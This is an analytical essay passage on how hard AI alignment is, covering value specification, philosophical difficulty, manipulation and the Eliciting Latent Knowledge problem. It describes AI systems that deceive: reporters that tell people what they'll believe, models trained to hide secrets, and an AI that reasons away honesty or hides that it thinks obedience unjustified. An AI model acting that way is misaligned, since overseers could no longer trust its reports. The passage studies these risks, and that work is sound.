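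Today's models can still be viewed fairly favourably despite these failures. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, evhub (2025) considers most current models pretty well aligned but is very worried about their successors.

### After the source problem became easier

AI companies have given their models an understanding of language and human values while making them capable, so someone working on alignment can now get it with almost no extra work. The original argument therefore no longer gives a useful lower bound on the effort alignment takes, though the rest of the work may still be hard.

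How much someone should lower their estimate of alignment's difficulty depends on how much of the work they had assigned to stating values. Suppose, for illustration, that a researcher thought alignment would take 1,000 researcher-years, with 200 for stating values and 800 for making an AI act on them. If stating values now takes 20, the total falls to 820. Someone who had split the work evenly should go from 1,000 to 520. MIRI's beliefs in 2016 therefore matter. Soares's figure of less than 20% implies a small change, while the prominence of value specification in MIRI's agendas suggests a larger one.

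But these sums treat the two parts as independent, and they aren't. People in the dispute had asked Barnett's side how, specifically, a model like GPT-4 would help with alignment, and the final row of the table describes one way. Kutasov and colleagues had Claude rewrite thousands of pieces of advice to fit the constitution more closely. The misbehaviour rate was about 1% with that step and 19% without it. Only a model that already understood the constitution could have done the rewriting, so the 800 researcher-years of work may have shrunk too.

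This also weakens part of Bensinger's 2013 argument. He wrote that programmers can't ask a superintelligence how to write the code they will build it from. That is still true, but they can ask a weaker AI that already understands what they mean, and use its answers to train the next one. This works only if the weaker AI helps honestly and the good conduct it teaches carries over to situations that neither AI has seen.

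## Solving ethics

A language model can give sensible answers to ordinary moral questions, even though philosophers have argued for more than two thousand years about what makes an action right and still haven't settled it. If alignment required them to agree first, it would be at least as hard as settling that question.

People who link alignment to ethics in this way can mean different things. Each demand in the table makes sense only for a certain version of alignment.

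| What people would have to work out | The version of alignment that might need it |
|---|---|
| The true moral theory | A superintelligence acts on its own values indefinitely, and nobody can correct it |
| How to do philosophy well, a subject called metaphilosophy | An AI settles moral questions for us that we can't answer or check |
| Enough moral judgement to avoid disaster | An AI follows its operator's instructions and doesn't cause a catastrophe |

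The demand for the true moral theory comes closest to a real reduction, at least if the goal is a Friendly AI that always acts rightly. The AI's verdicts on thousands of cases wouldn't be a theory, just as many kind people couldn't say what kindness is, but we could also ask it to write the theory. We would have to trust the AI, because nobody can check a moral theory the way the proof assistant Lean checks a proof. Few researchers are trying to build such an AI first.

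### The argument from philosophical difficulty

The computer engineer Wei Dai, known for his work on cryptography, makes a broader argument. Dai (2019), in *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty*, starts from the claim that a good long-term future depends on getting many philosophical questions right, and that these questions are hard for us. They include which beings matter morally and what makes something valuable. Dai lists five ways in which this could work out, assuming that nothing else goes wrong with the AI:

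1. People answer all the important questions in advance and program the answers into the AI.
2. People come to understand philosophical reasoning as well as they understand mathematical reasoning, and program that understanding into the AI.
3. The AI learns philosophical reasoning from people, or runs simulations of people who do the philosophy.
4. After building advanced AI but before settling space, everyone agrees to stop technological progress and spends thousands or millions of years on the questions.
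5. AIs are corrigible, meaning that they accept correction from their users. Enough users care about philosophy, and their AIs protect them and their share of the universe's resources until they have found the answers.

Dai thinks something would probably go wrong on any of these routes. Answering the questions in advance, or working out how philosophy works, would take breakthroughs in subjects where progress has been slow. An AI that learns philosophy from people may pick up mistakes that experiments can't correct. A pause lasting centuries would work only if everyone kept to it. Corrigible AIs leave the outcome to users whose values might change for the worse, while competition pushes AI companies to give those users whatever they ask for.

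Securing a good long-term future is a much more ambitious goal than intent alignment. An AI that faithfully helps its operator do something monstrous is aligned in Christiano's sense, but it could bring about a terrible future. Much of the difficulty would exist without AI. When the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah asked about a future with advanced technology but no AI, Dai said that moral progress would have a better chance of keeping up, but that he would still be quite concerned.

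The argument is limited to the methods it considers, though it covers five instead of one. One reader objected that claims of the form "there are only N ways" usually come from a lack of imagination. Dai replied that he had listed only the ways that he and others had thought of, and that a long search in which every approach looks hard is evidence that the problem is hard. The reader agreed that it was some evidence, but gave an example from physics of a method that worked without settled foundations. Soviet physicists rejected a family of theories for years because the theories' equations seemed to break down at very high energies. Physicists elsewhere found a way to calculate with them anyway, and one of these theories became the most precise in physics, although by the reader's account its mathematics is still inconsistent.

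People could also get a philosophical question right without solving it. Dai accepts that there is a "significant chance that we could just get lucky", and that answering the questions well enough for a pretty good future may not be hard, but he doesn't want to rely on that. Another reader seems right to conclude that the argument gives people a reason to put more effort into philosophy, because they might otherwise lose a great deal of value, but doesn't show that a pretty good future requires enormous progress.

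### Leaving the philosophy until later

Shah was most hopeful about building a corrigible AI, one that accepts correction, and then getting its help with the philosophy. Anything people could do about metaphilosophy today should be easier with such an assistant.

Dai replied that people's values might be corrupted during the wait. Somebody might use AI to change other people's values on purpose, or an AI might change them by accident while trying to help. Shah thought deliberate corruption was mainly a problem of incentives, to be tackled through policy. To prevent accidental corruption, he expected that overseers worried about their values drifting could tell the AI, and that a corrigible AI would then take care to avoid it.

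But it matters who the overseers are. AI companies compete for customers, so Dai expected that an AI would normally have to do what even a reckless user wanted. If the companies kept control instead, a few people would hold enormous power, and that could corrupt them too. Shah agreed this was a problem. He hoped that most of the power would stay with the overseers and that governments would stop ordinary users from doing serious harm to others.

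Dai and Shah also disagreed about whether AI would be good at philosophy. Dai thought an AI weak in philosophy couldn't help much with working out how to do philosophy, because that is itself a philosophical problem. He expected machine learning to speed up science more than philosophy, because experiments catch mistakes, and companies to spend more on technical ability, because customers pay for it. Shah pointed out that the internet holds a lot of philosophical writing, and guessed that AIs would end up with roughly the same mix of strengths as people. Dai granted that this might happen, since people acquired their philosophical ability in a way nobody understands. But he thought it was risky to count on, and Shah called that a strong argument for Dai's position.

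AI's mathematical successes of October 2026 fit Dai's point about catching mistakes, since philosophy has no equivalent of Lean. *Can AI do philosophy?*, from the research group Forethought, suggests having philosophers grade AIs, then having the best of those AIs grade the next generation, and so on. This can work only if a grader can recognise a better philosopher than itself. When Forethought interviewed Dai in June 2026, they still discussed whether people have to solve metaphilosophy before they can trust AI with crucial questions about the long-run future.

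Another of Dai's readers argued that intent alignment would make it unnecessary to solve metaethics, by which the reader meant how to decide on a correct ethical system. Suppose the head of an AI company tells an intent-aligned superintelligence to "maximize ethical goodness". He doesn't know exactly what goodness is, but if we asked him straight afterwards, he would say that it might include things he hadn't thought of, and that the meaning of his command wouldn't change if power later corrupted him. Those answers are part of what he meant, so an AI that does what he meant has to respect them.

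This argument reduces ethics to alignment and draws an optimistic conclusion, much as Karnofsky did with FAI-completeness. It's a good answer to the fear that one person's mistake about ethics will become permanent. It doesn't help if the operator has bad intentions, or if earlier AIs have already damaged the operator's values. The reader's example of such damage is an advertising campaign so persuasive that anyone in charge would sincerely order the AI to fill the universe with Coca-Cola.

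Dai gives a less fanciful example from China, where respect for one's parents became increasingly extreme, until people held up as a model someone who had cut off a piece of their own flesh to make a medicinal broth for a sick parent. He thinks status competition often exaggerates values in this way, and that it feels like moral progress to the people involved. If someone's values can change that much in ordinary life, and they have no interest in questioning them, it isn't obvious how an AI should help them. An AI told to "do what the operator meant" would still have a lot to interpret.

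### A conflict between alignment and good philosophy

In December 2025, Dai argued that training an AI to be aligned might make it a worse philosopher. Nobody has settled what values are, so a good philosopher should be uncertain about their nature. Some views worth taking seriously imply that an AI shouldn't always serve people. If there are objective moral truths, for example, an AI might be obliged to follow them even when people want something else. Or perhaps an AI's real values are whatever it would endorse after long reflection, which might not match ours. An AI that gave weight to such views couldn't be sure that serving people was right. It might gather useful resources and keep its options open until it knew more, as Dai thinks a wise but uncertain person would.

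Training that rewards complete alignment would then punish this kind of reasoning. An AI might respond by insisting that there are no moral truths, since that view is easiest to reconcile with obedience. It might express uncertainty about values in general but never about its own. In the worst case, it would conclude that its obedience was unjustified and hide this. Dai had hoped for AIs that were both aligned and wise, and this argument made him less hopeful, though he was unsure by how much.

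One reply was that a single AI needn't do everything. One system could do philosophical research without any view of itself as an agent, another could make plans on behalf of a human institution, and others could simply follow instructions. Dai's argument also explicitly assumes that the AI's philosophical conclusions affect what it does. Doubt about ethics need not make an AI act independently. A person can be unsure about every moral theory and still keep promises, and an AI that is unsure of its values also has a reason to accept correction, because its own reasoning may be wrong. The conflict Dai describes is strongest for an AI that has to be completely certain that serving people is right, but safety doesn't require that much certainty.

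Still, an AI could reason its way out of good values. Carlsmith's *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* gives the example of an AI that starts out committed to honesty, decides on reflection that honesty is misguided or less important than something else, and begins to deceive people. Dale and Saad's *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment* discusses arguments that evolution shaped our moral beliefs to help us reproduce, whether or not those beliefs were true, so we have less reason to trust them. An AI that accepted such an argument might stop caring about the values its developers had given it.

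Anthropic responds by ranking the commitments. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) want Claude to put broad safety ahead of its own ethical views when the two conflict, mainly because the attempt to give it good values might fail. This works only if Claude doesn't also reason its way out of the ranking.

### Doing without the true theory

In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at DeepMind, argues that looking for the true moral theory is the wrong project. He separates the technical problem of getting an AI to follow given values from the normative problem of choosing them. He thinks designers still have to make that choice if an AI learns from people, because they must decide which people it should learn from and whose conduct to leave out. But he gives two reasons why they don't need the true theory. First,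 every leading theory in Western philosophy either has some very counterintuitive consequences or leaves too much undecided. Second, even if someone found the true theory, they probably couldn't persuade everybody else with evidence and reason alone, so building it into powerful AI would mean imposing it on people who reject it.

Gabriel instead proposes looking for principles that people with different moral views could accept as fair. Designers might start from what people already agree on, such as basic human rights. They might also ask what people would choose if they didn't know who they would be or what they would believe, a thought experiment that the philosopher John Rawls called the veil of ignorance. Gabriel thinks such people would probably choose safety, and might also want some human control and limits on how unequally AI's benefits are spread. A third option is to combine people's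 actual opinions, for instance by a vote.

All of these have known problems. A survey of 84 documents on AI ethics found that they converged on five principles, including fairness and transparency, but differed a great deal over what the principles meant. Voting can fail to produce any winner. Suppose Ann, Bo and Cy rank three principles for an AI:

- Ann puts honesty first, then kindness, then respect for people's choices.
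- Bo puts kindness first, then choices, then honesty.
- Cy puts choices first, then honesty, then kindness.

Two of the three prefer honesty to kindness, two prefer kindness to choices, and two prefer choices to honesty. Whichever principle they adopt, a majority would prefer another.

What counts as fair is itself a moral question, so Gabriel hasn't removed the source problem, though he has probably made it much smaller. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues that people will probably find it far easier to agree on norms than on a scale for ranking every possible outcome. But they shouldn't leave it to a language model to reach that agreement for them. *Justice After Identity* (2026) warns that models may produce polished compromises where people still disagree, or retreat to safe abstractions that avoid deciding whose interests must give way.

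Anthropic takes roughly Gabriel's approach. In passages quoted in *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*, Anthropic says it cares less about Claude's ethical theorising than about its conduct in particular situations, and hopes that Claude, like a person, can be ethical without first resolving the philosophical questions. Lawfare, a publication on law and security, interprets the constitution as an example of Rawls's liberalism, which is based on principles that citizens with different beliefs can all accept, and questions how widely that framework applies.

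*Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas* (Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of how much the choice of theory matters. The researchers started with a small language model that would help with anything, including crimes, and wrote four constitutions. Three followed well-known moral theories, which judge actions by their consequences, by rules that everyone could adopt, or by the virtues they express. The fourth told the AI to be subordinate to people. A larger model used each constitution to rewrite harmful answers. The researchers then trained some copies of the small model on 500 rewritten examples covering many kinds of harm, and others on 500 examples of only harassment or only illegal acts.

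The narrowly trained copies became significantly safer on a broad test under all four constitutions, even on kinds of harm that the researchers had carefully removed from their training. The three moral theories contradict each other, so at most one of them can be true. Training on any of them still helped, so this much safety doesn't require a true theory. But the test consisted mainly of requests that an AI should refuse under any decent theory. The choice of constitution did affect how well the training carried over. The four ranked differently after narrow training than after broad training, so a constitution that does well on familiar cases may do less well on new ones.

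Some of the strongest pessimism about alignment doesn't depend on ethics. Yudkowsky wrote in 2022 that he would accept a powerful AI that carried out some crucial engineering task with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people, and that he would call alignment solved if there were any survivors. He excluded satisfying answers to moral dilemmas from what he meant by alignment. Every moral theory with a serious following condemns killing a billion people, so progress in ethics wouldn't help people recognise success by this standard. Yudkowsky still thinks the problem is very hard because he thinks the hard part is giving an AI any chosen goal, even one as modest as leaving people alive.

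### Extending concepts to new cases

Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic, rejects the idea that people must solve ethics to align AI, but thinks they will need AIs that do a certain kind of philosophy well.

He suggests that the strong claim comes from imagining an AI that we would trust to rule the universe. It would change itself without limit and then pursue whatever values it ended up with as hard as it could, so those values would have to be exactly right. He thinks people should build AIs that follow instructions and don't go rogue. His earlier *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be* argues that such an AI could be safe even if its motives were somewhat alien.

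An instruction-following AI relies much less on its concepts being exactly right. Yudkowsky has argued that we couldn't even build a machine that maximises paperclips, because it would seek out borderline objects that it counted as paperclips and we didn't. An AI that tries to be honest while doing its job, rather than to be as honest as possible, has less reason to seek out borderline cases. The worst kinds of behaviour are also easy to classify. It doesn't take much philosophy to know that an AI shouldn't kill everyone, escape from its developers' control or lie about its motives. And people constantly get philosophical questions wrong, from whether a hot dog is a sandwich to whether a remark was dishonest, without catastrophic results.

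Carlsmith agrees with Dai that a good future probably depends on getting questions about consciousness and moral status right. But he thinks people now have to take the next few steps well, as they have always had to, and don't yet need to answer those questions or even know which procedure would answer them.

But AIs will face situations unlike their training, and Carlsmith thinks dealing with such situations is a large part of what philosophers do. For example, philosophers long defined knowledge as a true belief held for a good reason. Suppose someone looks at a stopped clock that happens to show the right time. Her belief is true and she has a good reason for it, but most people wouldn't say she knows the time. Philosophers revise both the definition and their judgments about cases like this until the two agree. An AI trained to be honest and harmless has to do something similar whenever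 it faces a case its training didn't cover.

Ethical questions may have no correct answer for an AI to find. Carlsmith's example is whether people may use pigs for medical experiments. Two people could extend our existing moral practices to that case differently without either being mistaken, and we might still care a great deal that it be done our way. He therefore asks for *human-like* philosophy, the kind that people would endorse on reflection. He expects advanced AIs to become capable of it by default. Making them use it is harder, since an AI could know exactly how we would extend the concept of honesty and still extend it differently.

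Carlsmith proposes to work on this with familiar methods, such as training on good examples, having experts grade the reasoning, studying how it carries over to new cases and getting AI to help. Dai objected that human graders may not be reliable once a superhuman AI is optimising for their approval. He also pointed out that philosophers disagree so much that much of human philosophy must be wrong. Developers would have to impose one tradition on everyone, copy all the traditions with their errors, or find some compromise. Carlsmith appeals to what people would endorse on reflection to filter out the errors, but he admits that different people might endorse different things.

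### Manipulation as the hard case

In Carlsmith's main example, manipulation, people can't safely put the philosophy off. An AI much better than we are at predicting how people react will have to decide which ways of influencing them are manipulative. Direct brainwashing clearly is, but emotional rhetoric is a much less clear case. He thinks AIs systematically manipulating people could be an existential catastrophe.

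Suppose a patient is deciding whether to have an operation that 90 out of 100 people survive. Her AI adviser predicts that she will agree if it tells her that 90 survive, and refuse if it tells her that 10 die. Both statements are true. A human doctor also has to choose a wording, but can't be sure what effect it will have. The AI can predict the effect, so its choice of wording determines her decision. It could give both figures, but whichever came first might sway her.

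Asking her how she wants to hear the facts may not solve the problem, because the AI also has to choose how to word that question, and her answer may depend on the wording. Carlsmith gives two further reasons why asking won't always work. There may be no time, or the situation may be too complicated for any person to understand, as when an AI deals with a million other programs at once.

Whether this brings back the need for philosophy depends on how people build the adviser:

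- **A fixed format.** Like Google Maps in Karnofsky's example, the adviser follows one display rule for everyone, here both figures in the same order. The designers can choose the rule once, in public, without a theory of manipulation. The price is that the adviser can't adapt its explanation to someone who is frightened or confused.
- **Approval.** Developers reward the adviser when patients are satisfied afterwards. This is no protection, because successful manipulation can leave people satisfied.
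- **Imitation.** The adviser copies the conduct of very good doctors. That should work well in ordinary consultations. But no doctor has ever been able to predict patients so accurately, so the examples don't show how a good doctor would use that ability.
- **Waiting.** Shah suggested that an AI could hold back questions that might corrupt people's values until it had helped them develop a theory of how such corruption works. It would need some way to recognise these questions first. A crude test is whether the predicted answer changes with the wording, but that might flag nearly everything worth asking.
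- **Less predictive power.** Developers don't let the adviser model its users in such detail. One reader of Carlsmith's essay thought that a world where the manipulation example was a live problem would be "absurdly dangerous", which is a reason to prefer this approach. A competitor could still win customers with a more persuasive product.

Limiting an AI to a fixed format and weaker prediction largely avoids the philosophical question, but makes the AI somewhat less useful. If an AI adapts what it tells people to what it knows about them, someone, or the AI itself, still has to judge which adaptations are acceptable.

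Success doesn't require perfection, since people also influence each other in questionable ways. Carlsmith worries about *systematic* manipulation. Suppose a billion people face a yes-or-no choice, and an AI's wording changes each person's chance of saying yes by one percentage point. If the direction is random and independent for each person, the effects nearly cancel, and the expected number of people who say yes typically changes by only about 300 (0.01 × √1,000,000,000 ≈ 316). If the direction is always the same, it changes by 10 million. Copies of one model tend to share the same biases, so a shift in one direction is the more realistic danger.

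Developers could look for such a shift in the statistics instead of judging every conversation. But some shifts are good, since people who learn that an operation is safer than they feared should agree to it more often. To distinguish these shifts from manipulation, developers need a view about which kinds of influence respect a person's judgement, so even the statistical test depends on some philosophy.

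Building an AI that reliably avoids manipulating people requires much less than a solution to ethics. Somebody would have to get the concept of manipulation right in the cases that matter, but that might not help settle other moral questions, such as the moral status of pigs. The example therefore implies that alignment is at least as hard as getting a good working grasp of manipulation. Nobody knows how hard that is, and Carlsmith thinks our current understanding of manipulation is quite underdeveloped.

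The work also has to come early. Carlsmith would leave questions such as how to govern the settlement of space until trustworthy AIs can help with them. But researchers who use advanced AIs to study those questions, or alignment itself, will already be talking to systems that could manipulate them. Shah's plan to do the philosophy later also depends on doing this work first, because an assistant that shifts its overseers' values while helping them would also shift what they accept as an answer. Dai suggests giving the AI a model of what idealised versions of its users would want, so that it could later undo any corruption of their values. He wanted people to start on this early, because any corruption that happened before the AI switched to such a design would probably be permanent.

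## Getting a model to report what it knows

Carlsmith's medical adviser had to choose between two true ways of describing a risk, and it isn't obvious how it should choose. Many questions we want to ask an AI are much simpler. If we ask whether a diamond is still in its vault, only one answer is right, and we don't need philosophy to say what makes it right. But an AI might have worked out the answer and still tell us something else.

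*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, describes the problem of training a model to report what it knows, including facts that people can't check. Researchers usually call this problem ELK. If every aligned AI would tell us what it knows, then alignment is at least as hard as ELK.

### A diamond and a camera

Christiano and his colleagues imagine an AI that protects a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. The machinery is too complicated for people to operate well, so the AI decides what to do in four steps:

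1. A network called the predictor takes in the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions.
2. It predicts what the camera will show if the AI carries out those actions.
3. People, or a model trained to copy their judgements, rate how good the predicted video looks.
4. The AI searches through many sequences and carries out the one with the best rating.

But a sequence of actions can get the best rating even if a thief takes the diamond, as long as a picture of the diamond ends up in front of the camera. People can't follow most of the sequences, so they won't notice the trick by looking at the actions either.

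But if the predictor correctly forecasts that the camera will go on showing a diamond *because* there is a picture in front of the lens, the picture must feature somewhere in its calculations. The information we need is therefore already inside the network. We could install more cameras, but then our safety would depend on adding sensors faster than the AI finds ways around them. Christiano and colleagues would rather ask the predictor whether the diamond is there.

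### Why training can't tell two reporters apart

To question the predictor, we have to add a second part, the reporter, which reads the predictor's calculations and answers in English. We can train the reporter on scenes simple enough that people are sure what happened, and hope it also answers honestly about harder ones.

Two different reporters would do well in this training. A *direct translator* finds what the predictor has worked out and puts it into our words. For example, the predictor might record what is at every point in space, and the translator would check whether any point inside the vault contains diamond. A *human simulator* looks only at the actions and the predicted video, works out what a person who saw them would believe, and reports that.

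Here is how each would answer the question "Is the diamond still there?"

| What happens | Label in training | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays, and the video shows it | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it in full view | No | No | No |
| A thief takes it and leaves a perfect picture in front of the camera | None, because nobody can tell | No | Yes |

Training changes the reporter to reduce its errors on labelled scenes. Neither reporter makes errors in the first two rows, so training on those scenes, or on a million more like them, wouldn't favour either. Mistakes in the labels would make training favour the human simulator. If 10 out of 10,000 scenes contain a hidden theft and people label them "yes", the direct translator scores 99.9% and the simulator 100%.

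We can't find out whether the reporter is honest by asking it. Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* includes an imaginary conversation in which a model that tells people whatever they are likely to believe says it is honest, as an honest model would.

### Proposed fixes and their counterexamples

The Center looks for solutions through a game in which a builder proposes a way to train the reporter and a breaker describes a possible predictor for which that method would fail. The builder must then improve the method or show that the breaker's case couldn't arise.

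One proposal is to have a trusted person operate the vault and try to fool someone who is watching. The operator knows what happened and can label the scene correctly. A reporter that outputs what the watcher would believe then gets some answers wrong, while the direct translator gets them right.

The breaker replies with a reporter that simulates a far more careful watcher. Suppose the camera's software has 100 flaws that a person could think of. The operator exploits flaw 9, and the watcher happens to check only flaws 12, 17 and 90. A reporter that checks all 100 will catch this trick and any other an operator could invent, so it gets a perfect score in training. It fails later, when the AI tampers with the camera using a fact about transistors that no human knows.

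Another proposal is that we could penalise reporters for relying on late parts of the predictor's calculation. If the predictor computes events in order and produces the video last, the direct translator can answer as soon as the predictor has computed that the thief took the diamond. The human simulator has to wait for the rest of the video, because the thief's fake picture might tear later on and reveal the theft.

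To defeat this, the breaker describes a careful thief who first rigs the camera to show the diamond whatever happens, then steals it only if the theft will go unnoticed. Once the camera is rigged, people are certain to believe the diamond is safe, but it may still be stolen. A reporter can answer "yes" as soon as it finds either that the diamond will stay or that people will think so. The penalty favours this dishonest reporter because it can stop earlier than an honest one.

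We might also favour the simpler reporter, because a human simulator has to contain a model of how people reason, while a translator seems to need only a mapping from the predictor's concepts to ours. But if those concepts are very different from ours, the mapping could be far more complicated than the model of a person. Christiano and colleagues think this mismatch is a central difficulty.

### The prize contest

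In early 2022, the Alignment Research Center's *Prizes for ELK proposals* offered money for better ideas. A proposal could win $5,000 without solving ELK if it survived every counterexample described so far, so that the breaker would need a new one. A proposal that was new to the Center and either very promising or hard to break could win $50,000.

The first round drew 30 proposals from 25 people, and eight people won a total of $70,000, according to Alignment Research Center's *ELK First Round Contest Winners*. By the end, the contest had received 197 proposals. The center's *ELK prize results* announced 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000 each, for a total of $274,000, but nobody won $50,000. The winners included Karnofsky, who had defended tool AI ten years earlier.

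One winning idea uses a thief who raises a screen in front of the camera. Raising it takes one second on the first attempt, half a second on the next, then a quarter, and so on. By the tenth attempt, the screen goes up in about two thousandths of a second, between two frames of the video. Hardly anything has changed since the ninth attempt, so the direct translator still reports that the thief took the diamond. The human simulator changes its answer, because people can no longer see the screen go up. We could therefore penalise reporters whose answers change sharply when the predictor's calculations have barely changed.

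The counterexample is a predictor that stores what it knows as sentences. Adding the word "not" barely changes a sentence but reverses its meaning, so an honest reporter's answers would have to change sharply.

The Center found a counterexample for every main family of proposals, and had already considered ideas similar to most of them. This is some evidence that ELK is hard, but only by the contest's standard, under which a method fails if it fails for one imaginable predictor. The judges assessed the proposals on paper, so the results don't measure how many of them would work on a real network.

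### Would an aligned AI tell us what it knows?

Suppose we have an AI that is aligned in Christiano's sense, meaning that it is trying to do what we want, but we don't know how it was built. We want to know whether the diamond is there, so if we ask, the AI will try to tell us. Asking takes almost no work. For facts that the AI can put into words, this reduces the problem of getting honest answers to the problem of alignment, so alignment is at least as hard.

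But an AI can try to tell us something and fail. Most people who ride a bicycle can't say how they keep their balance. Likewise, one part of a network might compute something that the part that produces sentences can't express. Solving ELK requires extracting that information too, and the AI's good intentions may not be enough.

Solving ELK also requires a training method that we could apply to other networks, such as the vault's predictor, without much extra computation. An aligned AI can report only what it knows itself. We could ask it to study the predictor and build an honest reporter, but that might be a huge research project. An argument that relies on such research also proves too much, since we could ask an aligned AI to carry out any research project.

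An AI could be safe without explaining what it knows. It might consider only plans that people can follow, or its training might have reliably taught it never to interfere with cameras, but neither would give us a reporter.

It is harder to be *confident* that an AI is safe if it can't explain itself. Guard dogs can't explain themselves either, but we trust them because people have lived with dogs for thousands of years. We have no such experience with machines whose plans nobody can follow, so we would probably want to see what they know before relying on them. That makes ELK an attractive way to become confident in an AI, but there may be others, such as a good theory of what training produces.

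The 2021 paper doesn't claim that every aligned AI would solve ELK. The Alignment Research Center's announcement of the paper, *ARC's first technical report*, calls the problem "central to alignment". In the paper, Christiano and colleagues write that ELK is "much narrower" than alignment, though it may contain most of what makes alignment hard. They also say that people must "deal with or avoid" the risk that powerful AIs won't report crucial facts they know. People could avoid it by training only weaker AIs, on tasks that break down into pieces people can understand, and having those AIs look for a better approach. This wouldn't require solving ELK, at least at first.

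### What would still be missing

Suppose we have solved ELK, so that any network we train honestly answers plain questions about what it knows. We can then reject every plan that loses the diamond. But the reporter only checks plans, so some other system still has to find one that works.

The reporter also answers only the questions we ask. If a plan protects the diamond by filling the building with poisonous gas, the reporter will truthfully say that the diamond is safe, but it won't tell us what happens to the night watchman unless we ask.

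Someone then has to judge which outcomes are good. Christiano and colleagues hope that plain questions will be enough for this, because an AI that keeps people safe can leave the difficult decisions to them. They suggest that a person compare possible versions of themselves tomorrow, such as one who has eaten and one who has missed a meal, and choose which to trust with the next decision. That version chooses another, and so on in small steps, until someone much wiser is judging the distant future.

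Small mistakes could add up, as they would for someone who followed an oracle that is only usually right. Christiano and colleagues accept that the process might go wrong, but point out that people already take the same risk in ordinary life, since their choices today affect who they will be tomorrow.

Finally, the AI has to act on these judgements, which it might not do even if it knows them perfectly well. The paper illustrates this with a deliberately silly AI called Cakey, trained to bake delicious cakes, which takes over the world so that it can force everyone to give its cakes top marks. A safer plan would go like this:

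1. Search for instructions that would let people, with help from AI, bake as well as Cakey.
2. Use ELK to connect whatever knowledge those instructions contain to things people care about, such as whether anyone is still alive.
3. Have people use that knowledge to score possible futures.
4. Train a new AI on the scores.

Christiano and colleagues think much of the difficulty is in the second step. But they warn that even if the scores were perfect, the new AI might behave well in training and then cause a catastrophe. They expect methods for ELK to help with this too, because both problems require a way to favour an honest system over a dishonest one that scores equally well.

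If they are right, someone who solved ELK could align an AI with some further work. Like other method-bound claims, this sets only an upper limit on how hard alignment is. That limit is fairly encouraging if the further work is small.

### A method that works for every possible model

The breaker wins by describing a predictor that training might produce, however unlikely. Undecidability results set a similarly demanding standard, since they also cover all possible programs.

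Christiano and colleagues give several reasons for it. A method that works on human-level AI might stop working soon afterwards, when there is little time to find another. There may be no clear warning, because the failures that worry them most appear only once an AI can fool the people checking it. Testing ideas against imaginary predictors is also quicker than running experiments.

The main objection is that real models may be much easier to handle than the worst case. The Alignment Research Center itself wrote that its counterexamples "may or may not come up in practice". A reporter trained on easy questions may also answer hard ones honestly. In 2021 Christiano gave about a 50% chance that anyone could solve the worst case, which would be alarming if safety depended on solving it.

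Any method that works for every possible model will also work for the models we train, so the practical problem can't take more effort than the worst-case problem, and may take far less. Christiano and colleagues think that aiming for the worst case might still be the quickest way to solve the practical problem, because it lets them reject bad ideas fast.

The standard also matters for the reduction. Somebody who built an AI that is safe and always tells us what it knows would have succeeded in practice, but they might still have no method that works for every network training could produce. Worst-case ELK would then remain unsolved, so its difficulty doesn't show that practical alignment is hard.

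Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, have now proved a version of the problem with the two reporters. Their example is an AI that judges whether computer code is correct. An engineer checks its answers and never makes a mistake in training, but would miss some very subtle bugs. The proof has three main steps:

1. An AI that reports its own best guess gets full marks in training.
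2. An AI that predicts the engineer's verdict also gets full marks.
3. If the training method has no preference between AIs that do equally well, it may produce either.

Therefore, no such method can guarantee an honest AI. A further proof shows that if the engineer makes training mistakes that the AI can learn to predict, the outcome is worse, and the most capable AI must be one that predicts the engineer.

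The theorem doesn't establish how likely the bad outcome is. Many different rules fit any set of training examples, including those used to teach a network to recognise cats, yet networks usually learn to recognise new cats. Training also finds some rules much more easily than others. Honesty is more worrying than cat recognition because we can describe a specific wrong rule that fits the examples perfectly and might be easier to learn than the right one. The theorem doesn't rule out methods that look inside the network instead of only at its answers, and the Center had told contestants to look there.

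### Experiments on models with secrets

For years ELK was mostly a theoretical problem. *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* (2025) reports that ELK made sense as philosophy but that it was hard to think of experiments to run on current models. Other researchers have created such experiments by training language models to hide things.

Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, trained three families of models:

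- One knows a secret word, such as "gold", and gives hints about it but never says it.
- One follows an instruction written in code, such as to reply in Polish, and won't reveal what the instruction was.
- One gives advice suited to a woman (or, in another version, a man) and denies knowing the user's gender.

They checked that the models had learned their secrets. On tasks that needed the secret, the trained models did about as well as ordinary models that had been told it outright.

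A smaller language model then acted as an auditor and tried to guess the secret with help from various methods. It got one guess at the word or the gender and five at the instruction. The most effective methods started the audited model's reply with words such as "My secret is" and let it finish the sentence, which didn't require looking inside the model. Methods that read the network's internal activity also helped consistently, but less. For example, while one model was denying that it knew the user's gender, its middle layers showed strong signs of words related to women, though the researchers say they chose clear examples.

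These results are encouraging, but the task is easier than the diamond problem. The secrets are short and use ordinary human concepts, so nobody has to translate them. The auditor is told what kind of secret to look for, and a guess about gender will be right half the time by chance. Prompting with an unfinished sentence worked, which suggests that the models had learned to refuse in conversation, a fairly shallow way to hide something. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Finke, Bhatnagar et al., 2026) argues that success on models that reveal their knowledge so easily proves little, and presents a test model that resists more strongly.

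These tests are becoming broader. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* describes AuditBench, a set of 56 language models with hidden behaviours for auditors to find. But in all these tests, researchers planted the secret themselves, so they can check the answer. They won't be able to do this when they question a model about something that only the model has worked out.

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) tries to reach that harder case by training a model on judgements from evaluators of different quality and telling it how good each evaluator is. People then ask the model for the judgement of an ideal evaluator. For example, if the training levels run from 1 (a hurried reviewer) to 5 (a panel of experts), they would ask for level 100 and hope to get the truth.

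The Alignment Research Center had received similar proposals in 2022 and described one way they could fail. The model might learn how people actually produced the labels. Nobody produced a label at level 100, so the model might treat that number as a mistake or copy the most careful people it has seen. The method may still work well in practice, particularly if level 100 isn't very different from level 5. But experiments can test this only on questions people can already answer, because testing means checking the model's answers against the truth.

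### What counts as a model's belief

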